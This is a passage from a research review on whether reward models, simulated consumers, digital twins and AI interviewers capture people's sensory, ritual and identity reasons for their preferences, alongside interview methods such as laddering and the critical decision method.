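Sensory preferences matter more directly for pictures and audio. *Omni-Reward* (2025) tests reward models on text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. One open model, MiniCPM-o-2.6, picked the preferred output in 74% of comparisons between text answers, but only 59% for images and 55% for audio. Training it on text preferences raised its accuracy to 85% on text but lowered it to 51% on images. Written reasoning improved the weaker models, but made little difference to the stronger ones or slightly harmed them.

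In *RationalRewards*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built an image reward model that writes a critique before it gives scores. It grades how faithfully an image follows the request and any source image, its physical and visual quality, and whether any text is rendered properly. Visual quality is partly a matter of taste, but most of the rest is easy to check. On one test of generated images, the model agreed with people's choices 64.2% of the time, versus 59.8% for an earlier reward model, so these criteria capture part of what people prefer.

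The way the researchers prepared the training data could remove other preferences. They started with choices people had made without giving reasons. They told a larger model which image people had preferred, and it wrote an explanation using the same criteria. The model then had to identify the preferred image from only the explanation and the pictures. The researchers kept the 72% of explanations for which it succeeded and discarded the rest.

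Many of the discarded explanations were probably wrong about the pictures. But if someone chose an image for its mood, and accuracy, quality and text gave no reason to prefer it, any explanation based on those three criteria would fail the check, and the person's choice would drop out of the training data. An explanation that passes may not be the person's reason, because the check shows only that a model can predict the choice from it.

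## Language models that stand in for shoppers

Market researchers have begun to prompt language models to answer surveys in place of shoppers, a practice called silicon sampling. Unlike reward models, which score text, these simulated consumers answer questions as a person might. Their answers show which motives a trained model attributes to people. If those answers mainly reflect concern for price and performance, an LLM judge built on the same model may grade text accordingly, although none of the experiments on simulated consumers tested this.

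### Treats and routine purchases

In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) gave 12 language models about 140,000 choices between a standard and a premium version of products such as chef's knives. Most prompts began with a cue that suggested either pleasure or practicality. In one pair of cues, the shopper either has just finished a demanding project and feels that a knife would be a reasonable treat, or is making an ordinary purchase for no special reason. Other pairs contrasted an upgrade with a replacement, and a page of staff picks with a page sorted by price.

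The researchers took their predictions from a theory of human choice by Pedro Bordalo and colleagues. According to the theory, a shopper first classes a purchase as a pleasure or a practical task, depending on which past purchases it resembles. That class then determines how much attention she gives to quality and to price:

value = α_Q × quality − α_P × price

α_Q and α_P are the weights on quality and price. The shopper buys the premium version if α_Q times the extra quality exceeds α_P times the extra price. One of the premium fishing reels in the experiment cost $69.99 and the standard one $29.99, a difference of $40. Suppose the premium reel scores 20 points higher for quality. If the shopper would pay $1.50 for each extra point, the improvement is worth $30 to her and she buys the standard reel. If she thinks of the reel as a treat and would pay $2.50 a point, it is worth $50 and she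 buys the premium one.

Pleasure cues had a large effect on the models' choices. On average, a model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product after a pleasure cue as after a practical one. To find out whether the weights had changed, the researchers raised the premium price in steps, up to double, and separately made the premium description slightly better or worse. The theory predicts that a pleasure cue makes price matter less and quality matter more. Both shifts occurred in only 26% of the combinations of a model and a type of cue. In 62% only one of them occurred, and in 12% both weights moved the wrong way. (These figures cover ten models, because the other two don't reveal the probabilities behind their answers.)

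If the direction of each shift had been random, 25% of combinations would have matched the theory on both. However, all ten models consistently favoured lower prices and higher quality, so they weren't choosing at random. They chose the treat when the shopper called it a treat, but mostly without reweighting price and quality as the theory predicts people would. Sun and colleagues tested no human participants and relied on the theory and earlier studies, so people given the same prompts might also depart from the theory.

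The models seemed to distinguish between kinds of purchases. Cues made the most difference for products that were neither plainly practical, like dish soap, nor plainly pleasurable, like watercolour paints. The researchers also put eight example purchases before a question that had no cue. Models chose the premium product 74% of the time when all eight examples had pleasure cues and 49% of the time when all eight had practical cues.

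One result counts against the idea that models favour practical reasons by default. When the prompt said only that the shopper needed the product, the rate at which models chose the premium product was on average 2.8 times closer to their rate after a pleasure cue than to their rate after a practical one. For example, using invented figures, if models chose the premium product 70% of the time after a pleasure cue and 32% after a practical cue, they would choose it 60% of the time with no cue.

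However, "quality" in this experiment refers to specifications, which have little to do with ritual or identity. The premium reel has an aluminium body and six ball bearings, while the standard one has a graphite body and three. The descriptions omit brand names, and a model that picks the reel with more bearings may be choosing it for a functional reason. The prompt also ended with "Which option should I choose?", so the models were advising a shopper, and an adviser may recommend something better than the shopper would have bought. The result is good evidence that models don't simply prefer the cheaper option, but much weaker evidence about reasons that a list of specifications can't express.

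### Comfort, excitement and other associations

*Seeing Is Not Perceiving* (Tsai and Lai, 2026) came closer to testing sensory reasons. It repeated six published marketing experiments with two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and the newer GPT-5.4-mini, in place of the human participants. The models received the original images and rated the products. Both could tell a round logo from an angular one and a faded picture from a vivid one, but neither reproduced more than two of the six effects found in people. For example, people associate faded colours with the distant future and lopsided logos with excitement, but the models' ratings showed neither association.

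In one of the original experiments, people rated a product as more comfortable when it had a circular logo than when it had an angular one. GPT-4o-mini did the opposite for a sofa, rating its comfort 6.83 with the angular logo and 6.51 with the circular one. Its stated reason was that the angular logo suggested better support. A functional reason seems to have replaced a sensory association here, though a model's explanation may not be the real cause of its rating. The newer model's rating was higher with the circular logo, as people's had been, and its response referred to softness.

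That was the only significant reversal. In most of the failures, the models showed no clear effect in either direction, so those results don't show that the models favour practical reasons. Tsai and Lai compared the models with published results instead of testing new participants. The logo experiment had only 69 people, so some of the human effects may be unreliable.

Models do better when the task is to put associations into words. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (France and Albinsson, 2026) used data from 173 American students who had written their first impressions of five cities, including Las Vegas and New Orleans. Each student had also completed a reply to someone who had heard that the student had a great or terrible time there. Marketers use such tasks to uncover feelings that people don't mention when asked directly. Six language models did the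 same tasks, and their answers overlapped substantially with the students' in broad topics and associations, although the style differed.

The two results are compatible because people have written a great deal about what New Orleans feels like, but few have written about what a round logo makes them feel. Tsai and Lai similarly suggest that the captions in a model's training data may describe what a picture shows more often than how it affects a viewer. If so, models will miss associations that people seldom write down, whether or not they are sensory. The smell of old books should then be easy for a model to learn, because readers mention it often.

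### Digital twins of real people

A digital twin is a language model that is given information about a particular person and asked to answer questions as that person would. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins of people who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. They then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from luxury goods to hiring, in which they asked 1,784 people and their twins the same questions.

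| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, an accuracy of 0.748 means the twin was wrong by about 1.5 points on average. Giving the twin a person's 500 answers instead of no personal data reduced that error by less than a tenth of a point. The personal data helped more with the correlation, which measures how well the twins predicted who would answer higher or lower than others.

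A conventional statistical model also predicted people poorly. Peng and colleagues trained it on up to 650 people's real answers to each question, and the correlation between its predictions and other people's answers stayed below 0.29. A perfect score therefore seems out of reach, which makes the twins' correlation of 0.197 look less poor.

The twins were too much alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average a twin's answers were closer to those of a model with no personal information than to those of the person it represented. This is a problem for capturing reasons tied to identity, because those reasons differ from person to person. A simulated market in which everyone resembles a typical shopper will have few people who collect records or insist on paying in cash.

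Two of the 19 studies dealt with taste and status directly, and the twins responded as people did in only one of them. In the first, adding a digital certificate of authenticity to a luxury product raised people's opinion of its value but had no effect on the twins. In the second, both people and twins with high scores on a minimalism scale preferred sparse apartments. So twins could connect a person's outlook with a preference about interiors, at least when a questionnaire had already put that outlook into words.

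### Predictions that are too rational

Peng and colleagues list "hyper-rationality" among the twins' main distortions. On questions with a correct answer, the twins tended to give it when people didn't. The human participants showed the attraction effect that Simonson studied, in which more people choose a product when a clearly worse one appears beside it, but the twins did not.

In a classic study of organ donation, many more people agreed to donate when that was the default. The twins showed this effect strongly, but the people in the new study did not. On a less familiar question about green energy, the default influenced people but not their twins. The twins probably learned the organ-donation result from their training data, so a model that reproduces the result of a well-known psychology experiment may only be repeating published findings.

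*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) measured the distortion by comparing models' predictions with people's choices on 9,831 problems involving gambles. For example, suppose someone can take $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $12. The gamble has a higher expected value (0.5 × $12 = $6), but a cautious person may still prefer the $5.

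When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a person would do, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with picking the higher expected value. The correlation for people's real choices was only 0.48, so the predictions were too rational. Without the reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions were much less correlated with expected value (0.28), but they also matched people's choices less well (0.48, against 0.61 with reasoning). When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had done.

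People also assume that others choose rationally. In a second test, GPT-4o and human participants inferred what somebody liked from that person's choices. Their conclusions had a correlation of 0.97, and both were close to what follows if everyone chooses rationally. A market researcher who reads the answers of an over-rational simulated shopper may therefore find them convincing.

A model can overestimate how rational people are without overestimating how often they choose for functional reasons. A perfectly rational buyer can pay $30 for a record because she loves the sleeve, as long as she loves it more than anything else she could buy for $30. Tastes like hers play no part in these experiments, which use gambles for money. The experiments show that models underestimate how often people make mistakes, avoid risk or respond to the way a choice is presented, but they are weaker evidence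 that models underestimate how much people like paper.

The models that Liu and colleagues tested are now several generations old, and later work doesn't show a simple trend. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put classic psychology questions to older and newer models from four families. On questions about beliefs, such as estimating a probability, newer and larger models gave more rational answers. Gemini 1.0 Pro got two of ten right, and Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten. On questions about preferences, such as attitudes to risk, newer and larger models answered more like people. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of six questions, and Claude 3 Opus to four.

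Bini and colleagues conjecture that the models' preferences became more human partly because developers trained them on human feedback. If so, preference training can pass on human habits that nobody wrote into a rubric. But the comparison includes no models from after 2024, the questions are well known, and the models gave their own answers instead of predicting people's answers.

In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026), five of six models reproduced only 5 to 7 of 16 biases found in people. The sixth, DeepSeek V4-Flash, reproduced 11. In a vaccine scenario, the other five models refused the vaccine 0.2% to 9.4% of the time, while people typically refuse it roughly 45% of the time. DeepSeek V4-Flash's better score suggests that over-rationality depends a good deal on the model.

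### Predicting the average shopper

The most favourable evidence comes from personal care products such as toothpaste. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) used 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans had rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to buy a proposed product. The researchers work for Colgate-Palmolive or PyMC Labs.

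The researchers gave a model a person's age, income and other details, showed it the product and asked how likely it was to buy. When the model had to reply with a number from 1 to 5, it usually chose 3, although most people had chosen 4 or 5. So the researchers let it reply in a sentence or two. A second program then measured how close in meaning the reply was to five reference statements, one for each number, and divided the rating among the numbers based on how close each match was. "I'd probably buy it" might count mostly as a 4 and partly as a 5.

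With this method, GPT-4o reached 90% of human test-retest reliability. To estimate that reliability, the researchers repeatedly split the people in each survey into two halves and measured the correlation between the halves' average ratings of the 57 products. That correlation is about the highest any simulation could reach. If it were 0.80, for example, a score of 90% would mean that the model's average ratings had a correlation of 0.72 with people's. Plain numerical answers already scored about 80%, so the larger benefit of written answers was a realistic spread of ratings.

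This success is consistent with the poor results of the digital twins, because predicting which product a crowd will like better is easier than predicting one person's answer. Individual quirks largely cancel out in an average. Tsai and Lai cite a similar success, in which a language model predicted the results of 70 survey experiments about as accurately as people's pooled forecasts.

The method might score below 90% on other surveys, because the researchers adjusted their reference statements by hand to suit these same 57. When they withheld the demographic details from another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, its score fell from 92% to 50%. Maier and colleagues think the method worked because people discuss such products at length online, and they don't expect it to work where there is little such discussion.

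The surveys measured how much people wanted each product, not why they wanted it, which is a more basic limit on what they can show about motives. A model could correctly rank a mint toothpaste first because it is good value, while buyers like it for how it makes their mouths feel. The ranking would be right until a competitor offered the same value with a worse taste. The models' written answers were more detailed than people's and raised specific concerns about products, but the detail alone doesn't show that shoppers had those concerns.

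### Print, cash and vinyl

No published test appears to compare language models' choices with people's for print books against e-books, cash against cards, or vinyl against streaming. A few studies cover related questions about payment. *Generative AI for surveys on payment apps* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, compares answers generated by ChatGPT with a real survey of Dutch consumers. The generated answers reproduced some patterns in the survey, such as differences between users and non-users of payment apps. Springer Nature Communities' *Would you accept a digital currency from the central bank?* describes a study that generated 663 answers about whether people would adopt a state-issued digital currency. Neither study asked a simulated shopper to choose between cash and a card.

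Privacy is the advantage of cash that Europeans mention most, and models may handle it too rigidly. In an experiment reported in the Advertising Research Foundation's *Why synthetic respondents flatten consumer sentiment*, GPT-4o judged every scenario about personal data by whether the company had explicit consent to use it. The model missed how people's judgements shifted with the wording, their feelings and the social setting.

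The evidence on vinyl is only anecdotal. *R²ec* (2025) reproduces a sample output from a product recommendation system, in which a language model credits vinyl with a "unique and immersive experience" and CDs with "convenience and portability". In a test question in *ElasticMem* (2026), a classic rock fan can choose between the convenience of streaming *Led Zeppelin IV* and the experience of playing it on vinyl. Vinyl is the correct answer, but the question tests whether a system remembers what a user has said before. These examples show that models can state non-functional reasons to buy a record, but not how much weight a model would give those reasons against a $20 price difference.

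Atasoy and Morewedge's textbook experiment, in which students offered a large premium for paper only when buying, would be a good basis for a test. Researchers could ask a model what students would pay to buy and to rent each version. If its predictions were based on paper being easier to read, the premium would be similar for buyers and renters, but if they also reflected ownership, it would be much larger for buyers. The original results have been public since 2018, and a model might repeat them, so the researchers would need to use a different product and compare the model's predictions with responses from a new group of people.

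## Methods that ask people better questions

Simulated shoppers are least reliable where people have written little about their motives, so researchers still have to ask real people about those motives. The surveys of readers, shoppers and record buyers mostly asked a question once and recorded the first answer. Psychologists and market researchers have developed interviews that probe beyond the first answer, and AI researchers have begun to automate them. But the poster study found that looking for reasons can change a preference, and a persistent interviewer may also suggest a reason to the person being interviewed.

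### Laddering

The psychologist Dennis Hinkle devised laddering in a 1965 dissertation, and market researchers later used it to connect products with their buyers' values. *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation* (Reynolds and Gutman, 1988) sets out the usual procedure. The interviewer may start by showing someone three products and asking how two of them are alike and different from the third. The person says which side of the difference she prefers. The interviewer then asks "Why is that important to you?" and repeats the question for each answer. The answers should move from the product's attributes, through their consequences, to a personal value. One woman said she ate fewer flavoured crisps because of their strong taste, so she didn't get fat and had a better figure, which mattered for her self-esteem.

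An interview typically takes 60 to 75 minutes. About three quarters of people produce two or three ladders, and the rest can't get beyond one. When someone is stuck, the interviewer can ask about a particular occasion, or ask why the person *doesn't* choose the alternative. In one of Reynolds and Gutman's examples, a buyer of wine coolers (bottled drinks of wine and fruit juice) always chose the 12-ounce bottle "out of habit". When asked why not the 16-ounce bottle, the buyer gave a practical reason, saying it got warm before it was finished and wasted money from the family budget.

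In another of their examples, a person who likes the fizz in a wine cooler says that it has no benefit, and then that they have no particular reason for liking it. After the interviewer stays silent, the person says that the fizz is crisp and refreshing, especially after mowing the lawn, and that the drink feels like a reward for a chore. The researchers record the value as accomplishment. The silence may have given the person time to find a real reason, or it may have made them uncomfortable enough to invent one, and we can't tell which from the transcript.

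Laddering also assumes that reasons lead up to values, which fits sensory pleasure poorly. A third drinker says of a cooler's full-bodied taste, "I just like it", but the interviewer keeps asking until he explains that coolers fill him up, so he stops drinking early and stays awake to talk to his wife. Both reasons may be true, but the taste is now only a step on a ladder that ends in a good family life. A preference model trained on ladders like this might give too much weight to values and too little to taste, which is a different mistake from favouring functional reasons.

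Veludo-de-Oliveira, Ikeda and Campomar (2006) collect further objections to laddering in *Discussing Laddering Application by the Means-End Chain Theory*. Repeated "why" questions can lead people to construct rational arguments for what they do. People who know little about a product may make up associations to satisfy the interviewer, and people who know a lot may struggle to arrange their knowledge as a ladder.

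The analysis can lose reasons too. Researchers sort the answers into categories, count how often one leads to another, and draw a map of the common links. With 50 to 60 people, they usually leave out any link that fewer than three to five of them mentioned. No statistical rule sets this cut-off. It removes reasons peculiar to one or two people, as identity reasons often are. The map can also contain a chain that nobody gave. If some people connect heavy paper with quality and others connect quality with status, the map shows a chain from heavy paper through quality to status.

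Researchers still use the method. *Maize variety traits for different needs* describes laddering interviews with smallholder farmers in Kenya, and *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026) sets out a plan to trace programmers' reviewing habits to values such as professional integrity.

### An invented interview about a record

Longer interviews with record collectors have found motives that a short questionnaire could easily miss. In *As the record spins*, Fernandez and Beverland draw on 26 such interviews and conclude that the physical record helps people form passionate relationships with the music, the object and each other. In a student thesis based on 14 interviews with millennials, Sancho Hernandez separates apparent motives, such as physicality and ritual, from latent ones involving memory and identity.

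In an invented interview, the interviewer asks Maya why she paid £28 for a jazz record when she can already stream the album. She says the sound quality is better. When the interviewer asks why that matters, she says she can hear each instrument clearly. Both answers are functional, and a survey would have recorded only the first.

The interviewer then asks Maya when she last played the record, and she says it was on Sunday, after breakfast. Asked what she would have done if the record player had been broken, she says she would have streamed the album and started answering messages during the first track. With a record, she sits down until the side ends. Clearer instruments don't explain why she leaves her phone alone, so her reason here is ritual rather than functional. When the interviewer asks why it is important to sit through a whole side, Maya says that her father did it every Sunday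 and that her daughter now lowers the needle. She then gives a reason based on identity: "It's what our family does."

The interviewer could have planted the idea of a ritual by asking Maya, after her second answer, whether playing records was a ritual for her. She might have agreed because the description was flattering. The question about the broken player was safer, since she could have said that streaming would have been fine. The last question was riskier than it looks, because it assumed that sitting through a side was important to Maya, when she had said only that she does it. Her father is a good answer to that question even if he had nothing to do with the purchase.

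A reader can check the transcript to see who introduced each idea. Maya, not the interviewer, first mentioned Sunday, the messages and her father, but she could still have made the connection on the spot. A researcher could look for support in her behaviour, such as whether she plays whole sides without touching her phone. Keeping only the top of the ladder would also be a mistake, because Maya may care about the sound as well, and without it she might have paid £15 rather than £28.

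### Language models that ask why

Laddering needs a trained interviewer and takes an hour per person, so automating it is an obvious step. KIT's *New Publication in IJHCS* (2022) reports that people gave about twice as many answers to a laddering chatbot called Ladderbot, and that their answers were about 30% longer. In an experiment with 151 people, *From Prompts to Probes* found that people gave longer answers covering more themes when a language model asked follow-up questions tailored to what they had just written. But people would also write more and cover more themes if they were inventing reasons just to answer the chatbot's questions.

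*LadderTeam* (Aithal, Kotz and Mitchell, 2026) reports a stricter test. Its system interviews people about draft software screens, with one language model asking the questions and a second checking them. In the main test, the answers came from scripted users, each with a known final answer. These users stayed vague unless a question built on what they had already said. The system marked 214 of the 216 interviews as having reached a natural end, but only 175 (81%) reached the scripted final answer. In the interviews that missed it, the interviewer had typically accepted an intermediate answer as the final one.

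Interviews that moved from attributes to consequences to values reached the true answer 89% of the time, compared with 72% for the "five whys", a technique from Toyota's factories of asking "why" repeatedly to find the cause of a fault. QRCA Views' *Dolphins Volcanoes and Insights* (2025), an article for professional interviewers, advises against the five whys because the interviewer can sound like a "petulant toddler" and make people defensive.

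A scripted user can't be led, so this test measures whether the interviewer probes deeply enough but not whether it suggests reasons that users didn't have. Aithal and colleagues also changed the top of the ladder, so that a "value" has to be a concrete requirement that a software team can build. That makes sense for software, but a user who dislikes a screen because it makes her feel stupid must end up asking for a bigger button or a clearer label. A preference model trained on these interviews would learn functional reasons because the procedure accepts no others as final.

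### Projective and image-based interviews

Projective techniques ask people about themselves indirectly. In the best-known example from marketing, published in 1950, Mason Haire showed 100 women a shopping list and asked them to describe the woman who had written it. Half saw a list with Nescafé instant coffee, and half saw the same list with Maxwell House ground coffee. About 48% of those who saw the Nescafé list described the shopper as lazy, compared with 4% of those who saw the other list. When interviewers had asked people directly why they disliked instant coffee, most had said it was the flavour. But they apparently also had an unstated worry about how buying it would make them look.

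The women were describing an imaginary shopper, so their answers don't prove that anyone avoided instant coffee for fear of looking lazy. But Haire found that those who described her unfavourably were less likely to have instant coffee at home. When Frederick Webster and Frederick von Pechmann repeated the study in 1970, the instant-coffee buyer no longer had such a poor image. Instant coffee was ordinary by then, and a model trained on the 1950 answers would have been out of date.

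Gerald Zaltman of Harvard Business School developed the Zaltman metaphor elicitation technique, an interview based on pictures. Participants spend about a week collecting a dozen or so images that express their thoughts and feelings about a topic. In an interview of around two hours, they tell the story behind each image, sort the images into groups, and describe any picture they wanted but couldn't find. The interviewer uses laddering to connect the ideas. Participants also say what the topic does and doesn't taste, smell, sound and feel like, and help make a collage that sums up their views. The researchers then draw a map of the ideas that participants share.

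Philip Kotler and Kevin Keller's textbook *Marketing Management* describes a study in which 20 women collected pictures about wearing tights. Some brought pictures of fence posts wrapped in plastic or trees strangled by steel bands, which suggested that tights were uncomfortable. Another brought a picture of tall flowers in a vase, which suggested that tights made her feel thin, tall and sexy. A survey about fit and durability would have recorded the discomfort but probably not that feeling.

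Zaltman's interview is the only one of these that routinely includes questions about each sense, which makes it well suited to paper and vinyl. Participants also explain their own pictures, so the researcher doesn't have to guess what they mean. But asking what a book smells like will produce an answer about smell, even from someone who has never bought a book for that reason. Zaltman has reported that four or five interviews can produce up to 90% of the ideas found in a larger set. This suggests that people share many associations with a product, but it doesn't show which ones affect what they buy.

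Language models can now produce the same kind of material, as in the comparison with 173 students' impressions of American cities. France and Albinsson looked more closely at Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the settings at which its vocabulary was about as varied as the students'. Much of the model's variety came from invented compounds such as "gumboscented" and "walletemptying" rather than from a wider range of ideas. The students' answers formed topics around casinos, which the model mentioned too rarely to form one, though it had a whole topic on bachelorette parties. "Homeless people" was among the leading phrases in the students' topics but not in the model's.

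France and Albinsson recommend using such answers to generate ideas and try out a study before recruiting people, but not to estimate how common a belief is. This seems right, and it limits what the answers can add to a preference model. A model can generate the idea that somebody might associate vinyl with a dead parent, but an interviewer still has to find out whether anybody does and whether it affects what they buy.

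### The critical decision method

Gary Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Donald MacGregor described the critical decision method in 1989, after studying how fire commanders make decisions. Experts often can't state the rules they follow, so the interviewer asks the expert to choose a difficult incident from their own experience and tell the story. The interviewer repeats it back, and together they build a timeline and mark the points where the expert made a judgement. For each point, the interviewer then asks what the expert saw, heard, expected and considered doing. Finally, the interviewer asks what would have happened if some detail had been different, or if a novice had been in charge.

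Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter (1993) used the method with experienced nurses who cared for premature babies. The nurses could often tell that a baby had an infection before the test results came back, but found it hard to say how. By going through real cases with them, the researchers identified 70 cues, 25 of which were not in the medical literature of the time. Doctors can check whether a cue predicts infection, so this is stronger evidence than a long list of reasons for liking a poster.

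The method would be easy to adapt to purchases. An interviewer could ask a reader to go back over the last book she bought, rather than ask why she likes print. The questions could cover where she was standing, what else she picked up, when she made up her mind, and whether she would have bought the e-book at half the price. She might mention the weight of a hardback, but also that she needed a present by six o'clock. The method doesn't steer her towards either kind of reason, whereas laddering steers people towards values.

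Asking people about a specific incident still relies on memory, and someone who knows how an event turned out may remember noticing signs that she missed at the time. People may also choose unusual incidents. A reader asked for a memorable purchase will probably describe a signed first edition rather than the paperbacks she buys every month. Although she can describe what she looked at in the shop, Nisbett and Wilson's experiments suggest that she may be wrong about which of those things affected her choice.

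### AI interviewers

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model could learn what people want by interviewing them. The model asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up difficult cases for the person to judge. The topics were which articles the person would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what counts as a valid email address. After a few minutes, the model used the conversation to predict the person's decisions on new cases. These predictions were often better than its predictions from instructions the person had written unaided. People generally found the interview less effort than writing instructions. They also said it raised considerations they hadn't thought of.

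That last finding is ambiguous, because the model may have reminded people of something they cared about or given them a new opinion. The accuracy of its predictions can't show which happened, because people judged the new cases after the interview. If a question about hungry children changes someone's view of stealing bread, it will also change her later decisions, and the model will predict them correctly.

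Later work has mostly trained and tested interviewers on simulated users. In *STaR-GATE* (2024), Andukuri and colleagues trained a model to ask questions that helped it give users the answers they would ideally want. After two rounds of training, its final answers beat the original model's on 72% of tasks. *Personalized Reasoning* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models that had to discover a user's preferences by asking. In 29% of cases, the personalised answer suited the user less well than a generic one. In both studies, another language model played the user from a written profile. Every preference the interviewer could discover was therefore already in words, so neither study can show whether an AI interviewer helps people express something they have never put into words.

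Other researchers use models to interview real people in large numbers. In *Conversations at Scale*, Friedrich Geiecke and Xavier Jaravel built an AI interviewer that follows advice from sociology textbooks, and used it to ask people about subjects including the main factors in their decisions. Trained sociologists rated its interviews about as good as an average human expert's. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2024), a small study, university students answered questions about politics from either a human or an AI interviewer, and the two groups gave answers of comparable quality.

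For *Anthropic Interviewer* (2025), Anthropic used its model Claude to interview 1,250 professionals about their work. Of those in the general workforce, 65% described AI mainly as helping them with tasks and 35% as doing tasks for them. Anthropic's records of how people used Claude showed a much more even split, with 47% helping and 49% doing. This could be because the two groups were made up of different people, or because some people may take work from Claude and revise it elsewhere. But the gap would also appear if people prefer to describe themselves as being in charge. An AI interviewer can talk to far more people than a human one, but it still depends on what people are willing and able to say.

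A person or a model then has to read the transcripts. Ban (2026), in *Computational KJ-Hō*, gives the example of 40 interviews about a new drink, which take a team more than six weeks to transcribe and analyse. Ban proposes using a language model trained on market research, because general-purpose models in two preliminary studies missed distinctions that skilled researchers made. If a model files both "I like having it on the shelf" and "I can find it again" under "storage", it treats the first, an identity reason that the interviewer worked hard to obtain, as a functional one.

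### The moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman argue that you learn little about what someone cares about from slogans such as "freedom" or rules such as "never mention politics". Unlike most interviewers, they ask what a person pays attention to when making a choice that is meaningful to her, leaving out anything she attends to only because it helps her reach some other goal.

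A participant first reads a difficult question that a chatbot might be asked, such as a request for advice about an abortion, and says how the chatbot should respond. A language model then interviews her about what she would pay attention to in such a situation and writes the result on a "values card". Someone like Maya, asked about family life, might approve a card that listed moments when nobody reaches for a phone and small jobs that a child can do alongside an adult. The card describes what a ritual consists of, and she doesn't have to justify the ritual by a further benefit.

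The system merges cards that express the same value. It then shows participants stories in which someone moves from one value to another in a particular situation, and asks whether that person has become wiser. Each agreement strengthens an arrow between the two values. The resulting network is the moral graph, and the values that rank highest are those that many participants saw as an improvement on others.

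In a trial with 500 Americans and three divisive questions, 89% felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if it ranked another value above their own. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about an abortion, often ranked highest, although those people got no extra votes. A count of preferences would have missed these values, because few participants had that experience.

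These ratings show that people liked the process, but not that the cards were accurate. A language model wrote the cards and the stories, and it writes well. In the choice-blindness experiments, people defended choices they had never made, so a participant might also approve a thoughtful card that was only loosely based on what she had said. Researchers could test this by sometimes giving people a card written for someone else who recommended the same response, and counting how many object.

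The graph also ranks values by wisdom, which suits advice about abortion better than a choice between formats, since switching from e-books to hardbacks doesn't make people wiser. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), by Edelman and colleagues, extends the case for such detailed models of value to institutions as well as AI systems, but it is mainly an argument, not a further test of whether the interviews are accurate.

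### Reasons written by a model

A cheaper approach is to skip the interview and have a language model write the reasons. Dey, Joshi and colleagues (2026) did this in *PALMs* for people in the US, India, Brazil, France and Italy. They started with the choices between chatbot answers that Zhang, Milli and colleagues had collected. For each choice, they gave a language model the person's ethnicity, age group, gender, education and political leaning, along with the answer the person had chosen or rejected. The model then explained the choice using five social science theories, which cover personality, culture, personal values, moral intuitions and basic beliefs about the world. It wrote four to six steps of reasoning for each theory.

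Dey and colleagues trained a separate model for each country on the choices and these rationales. They rewarded each model for preferring the right answer but not for reproducing the rationale, because several rationales could fit any given choice equally well. Given a new question, the trained model writes its own rationale before choosing an answer.

With this method, the models matched their countries' populations 8.6% better, in relative terms, than the best alternative across tests of personality, cultural norms, values and morality. That is a gain of roughly 0.05 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged about 0.63. The models were also 5.2% better at predicting individual users' preferences. Training directly on survey answers didn't reliably help. CultureLLM, an earlier model trained that way, scored 0.48 for the US, below the 0.52 of an ordinary model given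 only each person's demographic details.

The rationales can improve predictions without being people's real reasons. Dey and colleagues describe them as plausible explanations, "not inferred ground truths about the user's inner states." The model is given the person's choice before it writes the rationale, and it would have explained the opposite choice just as fluently. Nisbett and Wilson thought people do the same when asked for their own reasons, but here a model is explaining a stranger's choice.

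The five theories also limit which reasons the model can find. None of them covers whether an answer is correct or pleasant to read. If someone preferred an answer because the other one contained a mistake, the model must still explain the choice by their personality, culture and morals. The procedure therefore attributes every choice to identity, which a rubric might leave out.

Shuffling the rationales among people who have the same demographic details and made the same choice would be one way to test what the rationales contribute. If the trained models predicted just as well, the benefit would come from general knowledge about groups and not from anything particular to each person. Interviewing some of the people would be a more direct check. A woman who preferred an answer because it mentioned her home town could say so, but that reason could not be identified by a model given only her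 ethnicity, age group, gender, education and politics.

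## Methods that observe choices instead of asking

Interviews reveal only the reasons people can put into words. Other methods use what people choose, what they will pay, how they feel at the time, or the traces they leave in their surroundings. Invented explanations can't distort these results, but each method leaves some motives impossible to tell apart.

### Training on choices people have already made

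Spangher and colleagues, who trained their full model on observed choices, argue that people learn the standards of a field in a similar way. A new researcher reads the official criteria but also notices which papers conferences accept and which ones win prizes. Spangher and colleagues consider choices made for a study more artificial, and suggest that people under observation tend to give preferences they can put into words. They cite Nisbett and Wilson, but the poster study supports this better. Nisbett and Wilson's experiments support it only partly, because they mostly showed people explaining their choices wrongly rather than choosing differently.

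One difficulty with observed choices is that people often like something without leaving any trace. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for chatbots. Few users stop to rate an answer, but many copy one, and the developer can record that at almost no cost. A copy shows that the user liked the answer and was inclined to copy it. If there is no copy, the user may not have liked the answer or may not have been inclined to copy it.

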